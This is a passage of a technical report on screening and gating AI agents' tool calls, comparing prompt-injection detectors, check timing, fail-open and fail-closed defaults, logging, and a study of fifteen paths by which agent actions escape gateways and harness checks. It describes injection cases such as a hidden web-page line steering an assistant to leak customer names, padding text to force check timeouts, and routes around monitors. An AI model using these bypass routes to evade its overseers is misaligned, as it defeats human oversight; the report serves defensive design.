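| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
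| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |

PIGuard flagged a confirmation that read "Password updated." and gave it the maximum score. Yet it caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, at the same 1% false alarm rate. It did better there because its published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. PIGuard had also trained on most of the attack sentences he used in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and it caught those no more often than sentences it hadn't trained on. Liu found no overlap between the benchmarks and the training data of Horizon-Labs, which included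 instructions planted in tool responses.

The catch rates are probably higher than they would be in real use. Liu chose each threshold on the same clean results he then scored, the attacks were fixed texts that didn't adapt to the detector, and real tool output is messier than simulated records. Apart from PIGuard, no detector caught more than 39% of the BIPIA attacks that asked for an unrelated, harmless task.

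Detectors with zeros in the false-alarm columns may still raise false alarms. Horizon-Labs raised none on 339 clean AgentDojo results, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 1% could do the same by chance. On τ-bench, where the sample was larger, its rate was 0.7%. At that rate, in the example of 10 hostile results among 10,000, about seven in eight alarms would be false even if it caught all ten hostile results.

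Chen and colleagues tested web pages, which the office assistant's fetcher returns. Most of their injections came from real websites. Every attacked page had a clean twin with the same content, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning which topics attract attacks. The test set had 9,175 such pairs. On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks (calculated from its reported accuracy and false alarms) but wrongly flagged 14.3% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and wrongly flagged 4.0%. A much smaller detector that the researchers trained for the task caught about 98% and wrongly flagged 1.35%.

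The same caution applies to that last result as to PIGuard's BIPIA score, because the detector was trained on other pairs from the same collection. The collection also started with pages that a classifier or a list of phrases had flagged, so the test leaves out injections that both missed.

Anthropic advises that a small, fast model can do the screening, but how well it does depends on its training and prompt. A small model trained for detection did very well here, while small general-purpose models with only a prompt did badly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 45.9% of clean HTML pages, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 66.9%. Google's judge hook uses a Flash Lite model with its own prompt, and wording makes a large difference. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one judge model's results ranged from catching 11% of indirect injections with 1.4% false alarms to catching 93% with 18.9% false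 alarms, depending on the prompt. A builder who uses a general model as a screen should test it with the exact prompt on the agent's own results before relying on it.

### A threshold for each tool

A screen can apply one detector to all results and still use a different threshold for each tool. This helps because tools differ in how often their results are hostile. Anyone can put text on a web page or in an email, but far fewer strangers can get text into a customer database. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision separately wherever the rate of attacks differs.

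Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 results are web pages and emails and contain 9 of the 10 hostile ones. The other 8,000 come from the database and contain the tenth. The builder keeps the original threshold for web pages and emails, with 95% caught and 1% false alarms. The builder raises the threshold for the database until false alarms fall to 0.1%, which also lowers the catch rate there to 70%. The screen now catches 9.25 hostile results on average instead of 9.5, and raises about 28 false alarms instead of 100. About a quarter of its alarms are real, up from 9%.

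A detector's false alarm rate also varies by tool. ProtectAI's second detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages in Liu's data but 66.9% of the τ-bench results, so a threshold that works for the web fetcher could make the database unusable. Subject matter also affects the rate. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on prompts and found that one with a near-perfect score on standard data still flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related texts. Shire and Kim chose the set to provoke false alarms, but an IT department's inbox may contain plenty of similar material.

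Builders have to set thresholds using their own deployment's results. When Shire and Kim trained the same type of detector five times, the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a threshold copied from another setup is of little use. Liu found that false-alarm behaviour was fairly stable across his two agent benchmarks, and it is easy to measure because it requires only clean results. But to be reasonably confident that a tool's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a builder needs about 3,000 clean results without a single alarm. The web fetcher might supply that many in a few weeks, but a plugin that the office uses twice a day would take about four years.

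## When does a check run too late to help?

A check runs too late if the harm happens before the check finishes, so the same check can be too late for one harm but early enough to prevent another. A screen on results can't recall a sent email, but it can still remove a hidden instruction from a web page.

The table shows what a check can still prevent at four moments, for each of the four harms.

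| When the check runs | Hostile instructions in a result | Private data leaving | Harmful action | Prohibited content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Can refuse a risky source, but has no text to inspect yet | Can stop it | Can stop it | Can refuse a known source, or block it in outgoing text |
| While the tool runs | Can cut off the source | Can cut the connection, but can't recall what has gone | Can stop whatever remains | Can cut off a download |
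| After the tool has run, before the model reads the result | Can remove them | Too late for this call, but can keep data out of later ones | Too late for this action | Can keep it from the model |
| After the model has acted | Too late, except to protect later sessions | Too late, though a leaked password can still be changed | Too late, unless someone can undo it | Too late, except to delete stored copies |

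Checking a tool call while it runs is useful because the request doesn't always show what the call will do. The command `python cleanup.py` doesn't show which files the script will delete, but the operating system can block each deletion when the script attempts it. Anthropic's Cowork has a setting of this kind that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them.

The model also has to request another tool call before it can act on what it has read, so a check before that call is a second chance to catch a hostile result. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an outside checker can allow or block each tool call before it runs (Microsoft, 2026). The checker receives the proposed call, the model's reasons for it and the outputs of earlier tools. Pangea, which sells such a checker, notes that Copilot Studio contacts the checker only before a tool runs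 and that its product doesn't scan tool outputs. A hostile web page would therefore reach the model, but a checker that used the earlier outputs could still block an email that the model tried to send on the page's instructions.

Even a check in the right place can run too late to stop harmful code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file contained an attacker's hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the hook ran before the question appeared. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such files.

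A check can also run too early. Anthropic warns that a harness must follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before it checks a path. Otherwise, a link inside an allowed folder can pass the check and lead outside that folder.

### An email through AISIX

According to its documentation, *Guardrails*, API7's AISIX gateway can scan a tool call's arguments with an input guardrail before contacting the tool server, and scan the result with an output guardrail before returning it.

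Suppose the office assistant's gateway is AISIX, with a rule that blocks customers' phone numbers. The model asks to email forty of them to an approved supplier, which the email server's own guard would allow. If the rule runs on the input:

1. AISIX scans the arguments, including the text of the email, and finds the numbers.
2. It rejects the call without contacting the email server.
3. It returns a failed tool result, which names the guardrail and indicates that it blocked the arguments.

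If the rule runs only on the output:

1. AISIX passes the call to the email server.
2. The server finds the supplier on its approved list and sends the email.
3. The server returns a confirmation that includes a copy of the text.
4. AISIX finds the numbers in the copy and withholds the confirmation.
5. It returns a failed tool result.

The supplier now has the phone numbers, and the error message returned to the model could make matters worse. AISIX marks both blocked arguments and blocked results with MCP's flag for a failed call, and a model often retries after such an error, which would send the supplier a second copy. The wording of the message does distinguish the two cases, but a builder shouldn't rely on the model to respond differently. It is probably safer to check emails before they reach the server and have the server return a bare confirmation that contains nothing to block.

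The input rule has limits too, since a request to send a saved draft by number contains no text to scan. An early check can also be wrong. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code's auto mode judges commands before they run. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it lets through about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for.

### Making the agent wait

A check can prevent an action only if the action waits for the result. By default, the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, doesn't wait when it checks a user's message. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that these input guardrails start alongside the agent to save time, so the model may already have used tokens or run tools when a guardrail triggers. If a developer sets `runInParallel` to false, the agent waits for the check to finish.

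Suppose a check takes 1.5 seconds, the model takes 1 second to request an email and the email server takes 0.3 seconds to send it. By default, the check runs in parallel with the model, so the email goes out after 1.3 seconds and the check fails 0.2 seconds later. If the agent waits for the check, a failure stops the agent before it starts, but a harmless email goes out after 2.8 seconds. A check that took half a second would be safe to run in parallel, since it would finish before the model had requested anything. Running a check in parallel is reasonable if it reliably finishes before the first side effect, which is hard to guarantee when the check calls another model over a network.

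Hadrian, a small gateway project, documents a compromise in which the check and the model run at the same time, but the gateway holds the model's response until the check finishes. Tool requests are part of that response, so the harness can't run a tool before then. In the example, a harmless email would go out after 1.8 seconds, a second sooner than if the agent had waited for the check before calling the model. The builder still pays for the tokens if the check fails.

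The same trick works for some tools. A harness could start a database query while a check runs and discard the rows if the check fails, provided the query only reads data. Doing this with the web fetcher would be a mistake, because a web address can itself carry customer data to whoever runs the site.

A guardrail on the user's message can't protect against an instruction that arrives later in a web page. For that, the SDK has tool guardrails, which run before and after each call to the tools they are attached to. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, and using blocking checks where starting the agent before the check finishes is too costly or risky. A half-second check on each of forty calls adds 20 seconds to the task, which is one reason to save the slowest checks for actions that are hard to undo.

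OpenAI's SDK also lets a developer require a person's approval before a tool runs. The SDK records the request, and the application can save the state of the run and resume it hours later. The user waits longer, but the agent doesn't have to repeat its work.

### When the checker doesn't answer

If a checker crashes or times out, a system that lets the call proceed "fails open", and one that blocks it "fails closed". Products differ in their defaults. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, Copilot Studio runs the tool if its checker doesn't respond within one second, although administrators can choose to block it instead. A MuleSoft policy that sends prompts and responses to Amazon's moderation service fails closed by default. *Guardrail Behavior*, another part of the AISIX documentation, describes a default that changed from open to closed in version 0.11.0.

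| Product | What it checks | Time limit by default | What happens by default without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Proposed tool calls | 1 second | The tool runs |
| Claude Code, command hook before a tool | Proposed tool calls | 10 minutes | The call continues to the normal permission rules |
| MuleSoft's policy for Amazon Bedrock | Model prompts and responses | 5 seconds | MuleSoft rejects the request |
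| AISIX, since version 0.11.0 | Model traffic, tool calls and results | Varies by checker | AISIX blocks the traffic |

Claude Code treats most other hook failures like a timeout. If a builder mistypes the path to a script meant to block dangerous commands, the script never runs and the commands go ahead. Anthropic warns builders not to "count on a stalled hook to act as a gate", and provides an `onFailure` setting that makes a failed hook block the call.

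Timeouts may not be random, because a screen that splits text into pieces takes longer on longer texts. If each piece takes 60 milliseconds and the screen scores them one at a time, a text of twenty pieces takes 1.2 seconds. An attacker could then pad a text to make the check exceed a one-second limit. Anyone setting a limit should look at the slowest checks instead of the average, and AISIX reports the time within which 99% of checks finish.

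Failing closed also has a drawback, since a late check blocks the call. If a checker misses its deadline at random once in 1,000 calls, about one in ten tasks with 100 calls will be blocked at least once. Cisco's *Fail modes* recommends failing open on developers' laptops and closed in strict production systems. But a developer's laptop can hold passwords and have access to live systems, so the type of machine is a rough guide to what the agent could damage.

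It makes more sense to decide tool by tool whether to fail closed. Before a call, a tool that writes should fail closed because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, while a low-risk read can often go ahead. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, from a small open-source project, follows this rule, letting only low-risk, read-only calls continue without a check. OpenAI also recommends failing closed when a review of a sensitive cybersecurity action times out.

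For a screen on results, the rule is nearly the reverse. A read can return a web page, which is where hostile instructions are most likely to be. If the screen times out, the gateway should withhold the page, since the agent can usually fetch it again. Sending an email returns a short confirmation, and withholding that can't unsend the email but may prompt the model to send another. For the office assistant, the gateway should therefore fail closed on web pages and incoming emails, and could fail open on confirmations that contain only a fixed message from the company's own server.

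### WriteGuard at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has built one layer that controls what agents may write across all its internal tool servers. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain in *WriteGuard* that these servers began as read-only, but employees then wanted agents that could act. The number of servers behind the company's portal grew from 13 in April to 27. Cloudflare didn't want to rely on the safeguards in each harness, because those safeguards vary and users can switch them off.

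WriteGuard gives each tool a risk tier and an on/off switch. Three tools for GitLab, a site for managing code, show how it treats different tiers:

- Reading a proposed code change is "read only", and WriteGuard lets it through untouched.
- Adding a comment is a "contained write". WriteGuard labels the comment as an agent's work, lets it through and records it.
- Merging the change is "critical", because at Cloudflare a merge typically starts a deployment. Cloudflare has switched this tool off for agents, so WriteGuard blocks the request before the tool's code runs and records the attempt.

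This combines the breadth of a global screen with the timing of an inline guard. Cloudflare could have put the GitLab rules in the GitLab server, but it needed the same rules for its ticketing system, wiki and office software, and it expected separate versions to behave inconsistently.

Each tool has a single risk tier, though, regardless of what the agent does with it. Cloudflare's sample configuration classifies sending email as a contained write and turns the tool on. If the office assistant used that configuration, an email with forty customers' phone numbers would go out, labeled as written by an agent. The company would still need its approved-recipient rule and a check on the email's text. WriteGuard is in private beta for customers, and Cloudflare is still working out how its risk tiers fit other companies' tools.

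The tiers could also determine what happens to each tool when its checker is down. A builder might let "read only" tools continue and block all higher tiers, which would be easier to maintain than a separate decision for every tool.

### What investigators can find afterwards

Suppose a hidden line on a supplier's page tells the office assistant to look up some customers and put their names in a web address on the attacker's site. The assistant fetches the page, queries the `customers` table and fetches the address, which sends the names to the attacker. The log shows three successful calls, all of which the assistant was authorized to make. Anthropic concludes that a later check of the log would find no signal of the attack, and prefers live inspection for this reason.

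That is true of a log that records only tool names and outcomes, but too strong for a fuller one:

- If the log includes arguments, an investigator can find the customers' names in the last web address, unless the hidden line also told the model to encode them.
- If it includes results, the investigator can find the hidden line itself. The attacker may have removed it from the live page by then, so the stored copy could be the only evidence. A detector released months later could also scan old results for attacks that the original screen missed.
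- If it includes provenance labels, which record where each piece of data came from, a program could search for customer data in requests to outside websites. This would work even for encoded names, provided the labels survived the encoding.

Many logs leave these things out, often for good reasons. WriteGuard's audit event includes the server, tool, risk tier, outcome, user, client and duration, and omits values that Cloudflare considers secret or sensitive. AISIX inspects arguments and results as they pass but doesn't store them as part of that inspection, though a company can capture content separately. The three calls in the example would look ordinary in either product's standard record.

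In a real attack on Cowork, an outside researcher's file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which was approved. A log would have revealed the theft only if it recorded whose key the request carried.

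Storing everything is risky because the log then holds both private data and working attacks. After Anthropic's internal exercise with the malicious prompt, staff shared the prompt on the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read messages there. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A company that uses an agent to review its logs has the same problem and should screen what that agent reads.

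Once an agent has sent out customers' names, even a complete log can't get them back. Anthropic is right to prefer live inspection, but the stronger reason is that it can stop a leak before it happens, since good records can preserve the evidence for a later check.

### What late review is good for

Some problems appear only when someone compares many actions. Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an engineer, Joe, whose account closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon. Closing one ticket is normal, so a check on each call is unlikely to flag any of them. The problem is visible in the total, although in this case a live limit on the rate of calls would have caught it sooner.

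The cleanup is harder. Joe has several agents running, and it takes half an hour to find the faulty one. He has also closed some tickets by hand, and the ticketing system records every change under his name, so nobody can simply reverse everything from that afternoon. WriteGuard's records would help because they tie each write to an agent session as well as to Joe. In the office assistant, similar records would let the company find every session that read a poisoned page and work out which customers to warn.

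Reviewing logs is also the safest way to tune a new check. AISIX has a monitor mode that lets all matching content through and records what it would have blocked, and *Guardrail Policy Behavior* recommends using it to measure false positives before enforcing a rule. LiteLLM has a similar mode called `logging_only`. The builder must switch to blocking afterwards, because a check left in either mode won't stop anything even if it runs in time. Microsoft suggests using the logs from Copilot Studio's checks to refine policies and to judge how well the outside checker performs.

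Isolating an agent can hide some of its activity from security teams. Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. The first version of Cowork ran entirely in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. That kept Claude away from the rest of the user's files, but it also kept the EDR software out. Customers' security teams could see that a virtual machine was running, but not what happened inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs only afterwards, too late to stop an attack in progress.

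Anthropic has since moved the part that runs the model out of the virtual machine, along with local tool servers, partly because the servers were harder to audit inside it. The code that Claude writes still runs inside. The office assistant's builder would face the same choice with the command shell. Putting the shell in a virtual machine is probably worth doing because it would limit the damage from a bad command, but the builder should first set up a live feed of commands and network connections from inside the machine. Otherwise, the security team would no longer be able to monitor the one plugin that can run any program.

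## Which tools and actions never reach a checkpoint?

A check covers only what passes through the point where it runs, and an agent usually has several ways around that point. Product documentation discloses some of these gaps, often in a single sentence on a setup page. Others appear only when someone compares the check's records with what the computer did. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) made that comparison in *guardscope*. They list 15 paths by which an agent can act, and conclude that a plain gateway checks one of them and that five escape every check outside the operating system's kernel.

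### Where OpenAI's guardrails run

OpenAI's Agents SDK has separate guardrails for input, output and tools. According to OpenAI, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer.

These rules matter once a builder splits the work between agents. Suppose the office assistant becomes a front agent that takes the employee's request, a research agent that reads web pages and documents, and a writing agent that gives the answer. An input guardrail on the research agent never runs because that agent is never first, and an output guardrail on it never runs because it is never last. The agent that reads strangers' text would therefore have no working guardrail, even though the code lists two.

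Tool guardrails run on the function tools a builder attaches them to. A function tool is a function in the builder's own code that the model can call. OpenAI's *Guardrails* page adds that hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's servers, don't use tool guardrails. Neither do the SDK's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and patching files.

Whether guardrails cover an MCP tool depends on who connects to the server. Arcjet, a security company, reviewed OpenAI's documentation on 25 September 2026. According to its reading, tool guardrails can also cover tools from a local MCP server if the builder configures them for that server, but they don't cover hosted MCP tools or handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. Arcjet sells its own checks for the same SDK, so it has a reason to point out gaps in OpenAI's. But it reports that its own product has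 the same gaps and doesn't cover MCP servers of any kind.

OpenAI's Python guide to MCP explains that the model calls tools on a hosted MCP server without a callback to the builder's program. A guardrail in that program therefore can't check those calls.

The table shows one way a builder might move the office assistant's five plugins to the SDK.

| Plugin | How the SDK provides it | Can a tool guardrail run? |
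|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Function tool | Yes, if the builder attaches one |
| Document store | Local MCP server | Yes, if the builder configures it (on Arcjet's reading) |
| Email | Hosted MCP tool | No |
| Web fetcher | Hosted web search | No |
| Command shell | Built-in shell tool | No |

The three plugins without a tool guardrail include the one that reads strangers' web pages and the one that can run any program.

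Human approval covers more than guardrails do. OpenAI recommends it for shell commands and sensitive MCP actions, and the run pauses for it even when the tool belongs to an agent deeper in the workflow, such as after a handoff. A builder can also require approval for particular hosted MCP tools and have code approve or reject the calls instead of a person. However, OpenAI's JavaScript guide to MCP lists "never" as the default for hosted tools, so the builder has to turn approval on. Approval also comes before the call, so it can't remove a hidden instruction from the tool's result.

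A builder who wants to screen those results should connect to the server from the builder's own side. For local or private servers, according to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, the builder's program controls the connection, the approvals and the network boundaries. In the Agents API, which runs agents as a service, the builder has a similar choice between starting an MCP connection from OpenAI's service and starting it from the session's environment, which can be on the builder's machines. A connection from OpenAI's service wouldn't normally pass through a company's gateway. A builder could probably route it through the gateway by giving OpenAI the gateway's address instead of the server's, but the gateway would then have to be reachable from the internet.

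OpenAI also warns that applications built with the SDK don't inherit Auto-review, the automatic reviewer in Codex. A team used to Codex could easily assume they do.

### Checks on the model that miss the tools

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails checks each prompt before the model runs and each response afterwards. An administrator can make it mandatory for every model call in a company's account. This sounds like full coverage, but AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* lists four gaps that remain for agents:

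- The arguments that the model chooses go to the tool unchecked.
- Data from tools and other outside sources enters the agent without validation.
- The agent may treat misleading content from such a source as authoritative, for example when it gives advice on loans or health.
- One agent can pass bad content to the next.

The list is surprising because a tool request is part of the model's response and a tool result is part of the next prompt. AWS doesn't explain why a check on all prompts and responses would miss them. Part of the reason may be that builders can tag the parts of a prompt that need checking, which makes the guardrail skip the rest. Bedrock users can test whether their guardrail checks tool results by setting it to block a harmless word and putting that word in a tool result.

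AWS's remedy is to add three checks through hooks in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents. They run on incoming messages, on the arguments before each tool call and on the result after it. The sample code that AWS provides covers less than the article's description of it:

- The check on incoming data is supposed to cover data from other agents and tool servers, but the code inspects only the text of the latest user message.
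- The check on arguments inspects only plain strings. The text of an email is a string, but a tool that takes its recipients as a list would get no check on them.
- The check on results inspects only text blocks, so it skips images.

A builder can apply the hook to all tools or only to named ones. In AWS's second example, one hook covers a web search tool and another covers a customer data tool. That lets the builder match each guardrail to the tool's risk, but a plugin installed later would have no check. It is safer to apply one hook to every tool and then add stricter hooks for particular tools.

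In AISIX, the gateway from the earlier email example, guardrails do nothing until a builder attaches them to the whole environment, a tool server, a caller's key, a team or a model. AISIX's *Guardrails* page states that a guardrail attached to a model never runs on an MCP call, because a tool call involves no model. This is easy to miss because the same guardrails can be used for both model traffic and tool calls. A company could attach its phone-number rule to a model, see it block numbers in chat, and wrongly assume that it also runs on calls to the email server.

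If a builder misspells a server's name in an AISIX configuration file, AISIX accepts the file and the guardrail protects nothing. The cloud version rejects a guardrail attached to a server that isn't available in that environment.

Even a correctly attached guardrail runs only on tool calls and their results. AISIX doesn't scan the list of tools, on the grounds that it carries no tool content, but the list includes tool descriptions, where a "line jumping" attack puts its instructions. In results, AISIX scans text blocks, the titles and descriptions of links, the text of embedded files and every string in structured data. It doesn't decode images or scan a resource's name, which it treats as an identifier. It also lets through protocol errors that have no result attached.

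### agentgateway's two sets of guards

agentgateway, an open-source gateway for model and tool traffic, has one set of guards for each. Its MCP guardrails can inspect both arguments and results. But they run only for the MCP methods that the builder selects, as agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails* explains. A builder who selects only tool calls leaves out the other things a harness can request from a tool server, such as files and ready-made prompts. agentgateway also has authorization rules that do cover files and prompts, but these can't read a tool's arguments. They could keep the office assistant from using email at all, but they couldn't limit it to approved recipients.

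Its other guards, called prompt guards, inspect requests to the model. In version 1.5, according to agentgateway's *Release notes*, they inspected tool content only if the builder opted in, and only the guard that matches text patterns supported that option. The notes for version 1.6 don't mention any change to this. Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners*, a third-party directory, reports that version 1.7.0, which it dates to 27 October 2026, makes prompt guards inspect tool outputs by default. That report rests on one sentence and is unconfirmed. A builder can avoid relying on the default by setting the option explicitly.

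Prompt guards are worth the trouble because they can screen results that a gateway in front of the tool servers misses. The harness has to put any tool's result in the next prompt before the model can read it. In the office assistant, results from the document store and the shell never pass through the company's gateway. If the assistant's prompts went through agentgateway, a prompt guard could screen both. The guard would miss the results of hosted tools, at least the first time the model reads them, because those results reach the model inside the provider's service.

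Coverage can also change with the gateway's version. Before version 1.5, if a builder attached an AI policy to a model provider and set even one AI option on the provider's own entry, agentgateway dropped the whole attached policy, including its prompt guards. It now merges the two. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a similar gap from before version 1.4.0. When a request was too large for the gateway's buffer, the content a policy inspected could differ from the content the gateway sent on. Version 1.6 rejects MCP requests over the limit. It also reports every guard that ran, including those that allowed the content, so a builder can distinguish a clean result from an unchecked one.

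### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues started from the agent instead of from a product. They listed the ways an agent's decision can take effect, then worked out which of these a check in a given place would catch. Each path has one of four outcomes:

- **Checked:** the action passes through a point that applies a policy.
- **Prevented:** something outside the policy blocks the action, such as a network filter.
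- **Bypassed:** the action passes through neither and takes effect.
- **Conditional:** the outcome depends on how the builder has connected the parts.

The table groups the 15 paths into the study's nine families. For each family, it shows how many paths a check would cover if placed in a plain gateway in front of remote tool servers, in the harness's own permission system, or in the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs or use the network.

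| Family | Paths | Gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness's own process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Programs that the harness starts | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Network connections other than tool calls | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Calls to remote tool servers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to local tool servers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tools that call other tools | 1 | Conditional | 0 | 1 |
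| Work passed to another agent | 1 | Conditional | Conditional | 1 |
| Work left for a scheduler or background service | 1 | 0 | 0 | Conditional |
| Effects and messages outside tool calls | 3 | 0, with 1 conditional | 0 | 3 |
| **Total checked** | **15** | **1** | **5** | **13** |

The full study covers eight placements. Four of them use a gateway, and one of those combines it with harness permissions. The other three differ in what goes through the gateway and what is blocked. The plain version leaves the agent free to use the network directly, a stricter version blocks that, and the strictest also sends calls to local tool servers through the gateway. Counting the outcomes in Toyoda and colleagues' matrix gives these totals:

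| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Conditional | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Plain gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway, direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Same, with local tool servers behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and a plain gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
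| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products by placement, mostly from source code and documentation. Gateways were the largest group, so for a builder with many plugins, the easiest kind of check to buy covers few paths.

The kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about them. When an agent reads a file, a gateway receives the tool's name and the file's path, and the harness also has the context of the session. The kernel receives only a request from some process to open a file at that path, with no record of which tool is involved, and it gets similar requests from every other program on the computer. A kernel check could keep the office assistant out of a folder, but it couldn't apply a rule that depends on what the employee asked for.

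A kernel check reveals even less about the use of remote tools. It runs on the same machine as the agent, while the office assistant's email server runs elsewhere. When the assistant sends an email, the kernel handles a network connection to the gateway, and the connection's address doesn't show who will receive the email.

Five paths bypass every placement except the kernel. They come from five different families:

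- operations that the harness's process carries out directly
- programs that keep running after the tool call has returned
- traffic through another program on the same machine
- work left for a scheduler or background service
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

The first of these is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give the example of Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files, but Claude Code has hooks that run on every tool call, so a builder could check an edit before it happens. In that harness, at least, there may be only four paths that avoid a checkpoint. The classification fits better when code inside a tool opens a file without making a separate request that the harness could check.

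The list of 15 paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues derived it from how real harnesses behave, in discussion with two AI models that proposed and reviewed candidate lists. This method is reasonable, but it can't prove that no other paths exist. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system whose kernel checks an agent's tool calls. In the first version of the paper, Son claimed that the check covered all of 123 paths. After rebuilding the test, Son counted 59 paths and found six that reached system resources without a check. This count is higher than 15 because it covers individual tools and functions instead of general routes. Since even the designer of an operating system missed six paths, a company that assembles an agent from other firms' plugins should expect to miss some too.

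### Fifteen actions under each placement

To test their matrix, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions under each placement. Seven were calls to remote or local tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or used the network without going through a tool server. A script fed the actions to a real harness without a language model, so every run attempted the same actions. The researchers started each run only after confirming that the check could refuse a forbidden action.

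The researchers then compared the check's log with a kernel-level record from Tracee, a separate monitoring program. An action counted as a bypass if it appeared in the kernel record but the check had logged no decision about it. If the check had logged a refusal, the kernel record had to confirm that the action never took place. This is much better evidence than a gateway's own log, which can't include actions that never reached the gateway.

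In most runs, the gateway was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. On its own, it checked only calls to remote tool servers. Blocking direct network access also prevented two network actions, and the kernel record confirmed that neither went out. When the local tool servers were put behind the gateway as well, it checked all seven tool calls. That left six of the 15 actions neither checked nor prevented.

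The harness's own permission system also checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect without any policy decision, even with a gateway added. The combination of harness and gateway therefore handled seven of the 15 actions, while the strictest gateway setup handled nine. The network block handled the two extra actions, and a builder could add it to either setup.

The kernel control, a research system called ActPlane, also missed eight actions, but almost the opposite ones. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message. It checked the other seven actions, none of which used a tool server, and killed one of them, a program, as it started. A kernel control checks only the operations for which it has a hook, and ActPlane had no hook that caught the eight it missed. The matrix therefore shows the most paths a kernel control could check, which is 13, or 14 if a hook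 also catches work left for a scheduler or background service. A real product may cover far fewer.

With the plain gateway, a second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts as the first. The researchers also compared two types of processor on five placements and got identical counts.

The results have several limits:

- The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths. Of the five paths that escape every placement except the kernel, the runs tested only direct operations. The other four rest on analysis, as does every conditional outcome.
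- "Eight of 15" isn't a failure rate. The researchers chose the mix of actions, and an office assistant that mostly calls tool servers would bypass its checks much less often than one that mostly runs scripts.
- The matrix predicts that harness permissions check the programs an agent starts, but in the runs the actions that started programs went unchecked. The researchers don't count that path among the four they tested, so these programs probably started from code inside the harness and not through a request to it. The prediction remains untested.
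- An action counts as checked even if the check makes the wrong decision. A policy that refused one test action and approved everything else would score as well as a careful one.

The last limit matters most for screening results. The study measures whether an action reaches a check, and most of its paths are ways for an agent to act on the world. It doesn't measure whether a screen would recognise the hidden line on a supplier's web page, so a gateway could pass all of these tests with a detector that misses most attacks.

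"Checked" can also overstate coverage when a tool call runs a program. If the program finishes before the call returns, the matrix counts everything it does as covered by the check on the original request. But a request such as `python cleanup.py` may show little of what the program will do.

### Adding a second check

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements outside the kernel adds information but not coverage, because five paths bypass all of these placements. The matrix confirms that no combination can catch those five. But a combination could still catch more of the other ten paths than a single placement does, and the matrix suggests that it does.

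The clearest problem is in the table's row for harness permissions combined with a plain gateway, which has the same totals as the row for harness permissions alone. The matrix lists two paths as conditional under a plain gateway but bypassed under the combination. One is a tool that calls another tool, which a gateway checks if the inner call goes through it. The other is a request to a tool server for something other than a tool call, which a gateway checks if it evaluates such requests. Adding harness permissions doesn't route either kind of traffic around the gateway, so both paths should probably be conditional under the combination too. That would reduce its bypassed paths from nine to seven. The test runs don't show whether this is right, because neither path was among the four that the researchers tested.

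The conclusion also depends on which check the builder already has. Adding a plain gateway to harness permissions gains at most those two conditional paths. The office assistant's company already has a plain gateway, so adding harness permissions would take its builder from one checked path to five, even in the matrix as it stands.

The matrix has no row for the strictest gateway combined with harness permissions, but we can make a rough estimate by taking the better of their two outcomes for each path. Together, they would check five paths, prevent one, and let five escape, with the other four conditional. Nine paths escape with harness permissions alone, and seven with the strictest gateway alone. The combination would therefore add coverage as well as information, but how much coverage depends on how the builder sets up the four conditional paths.

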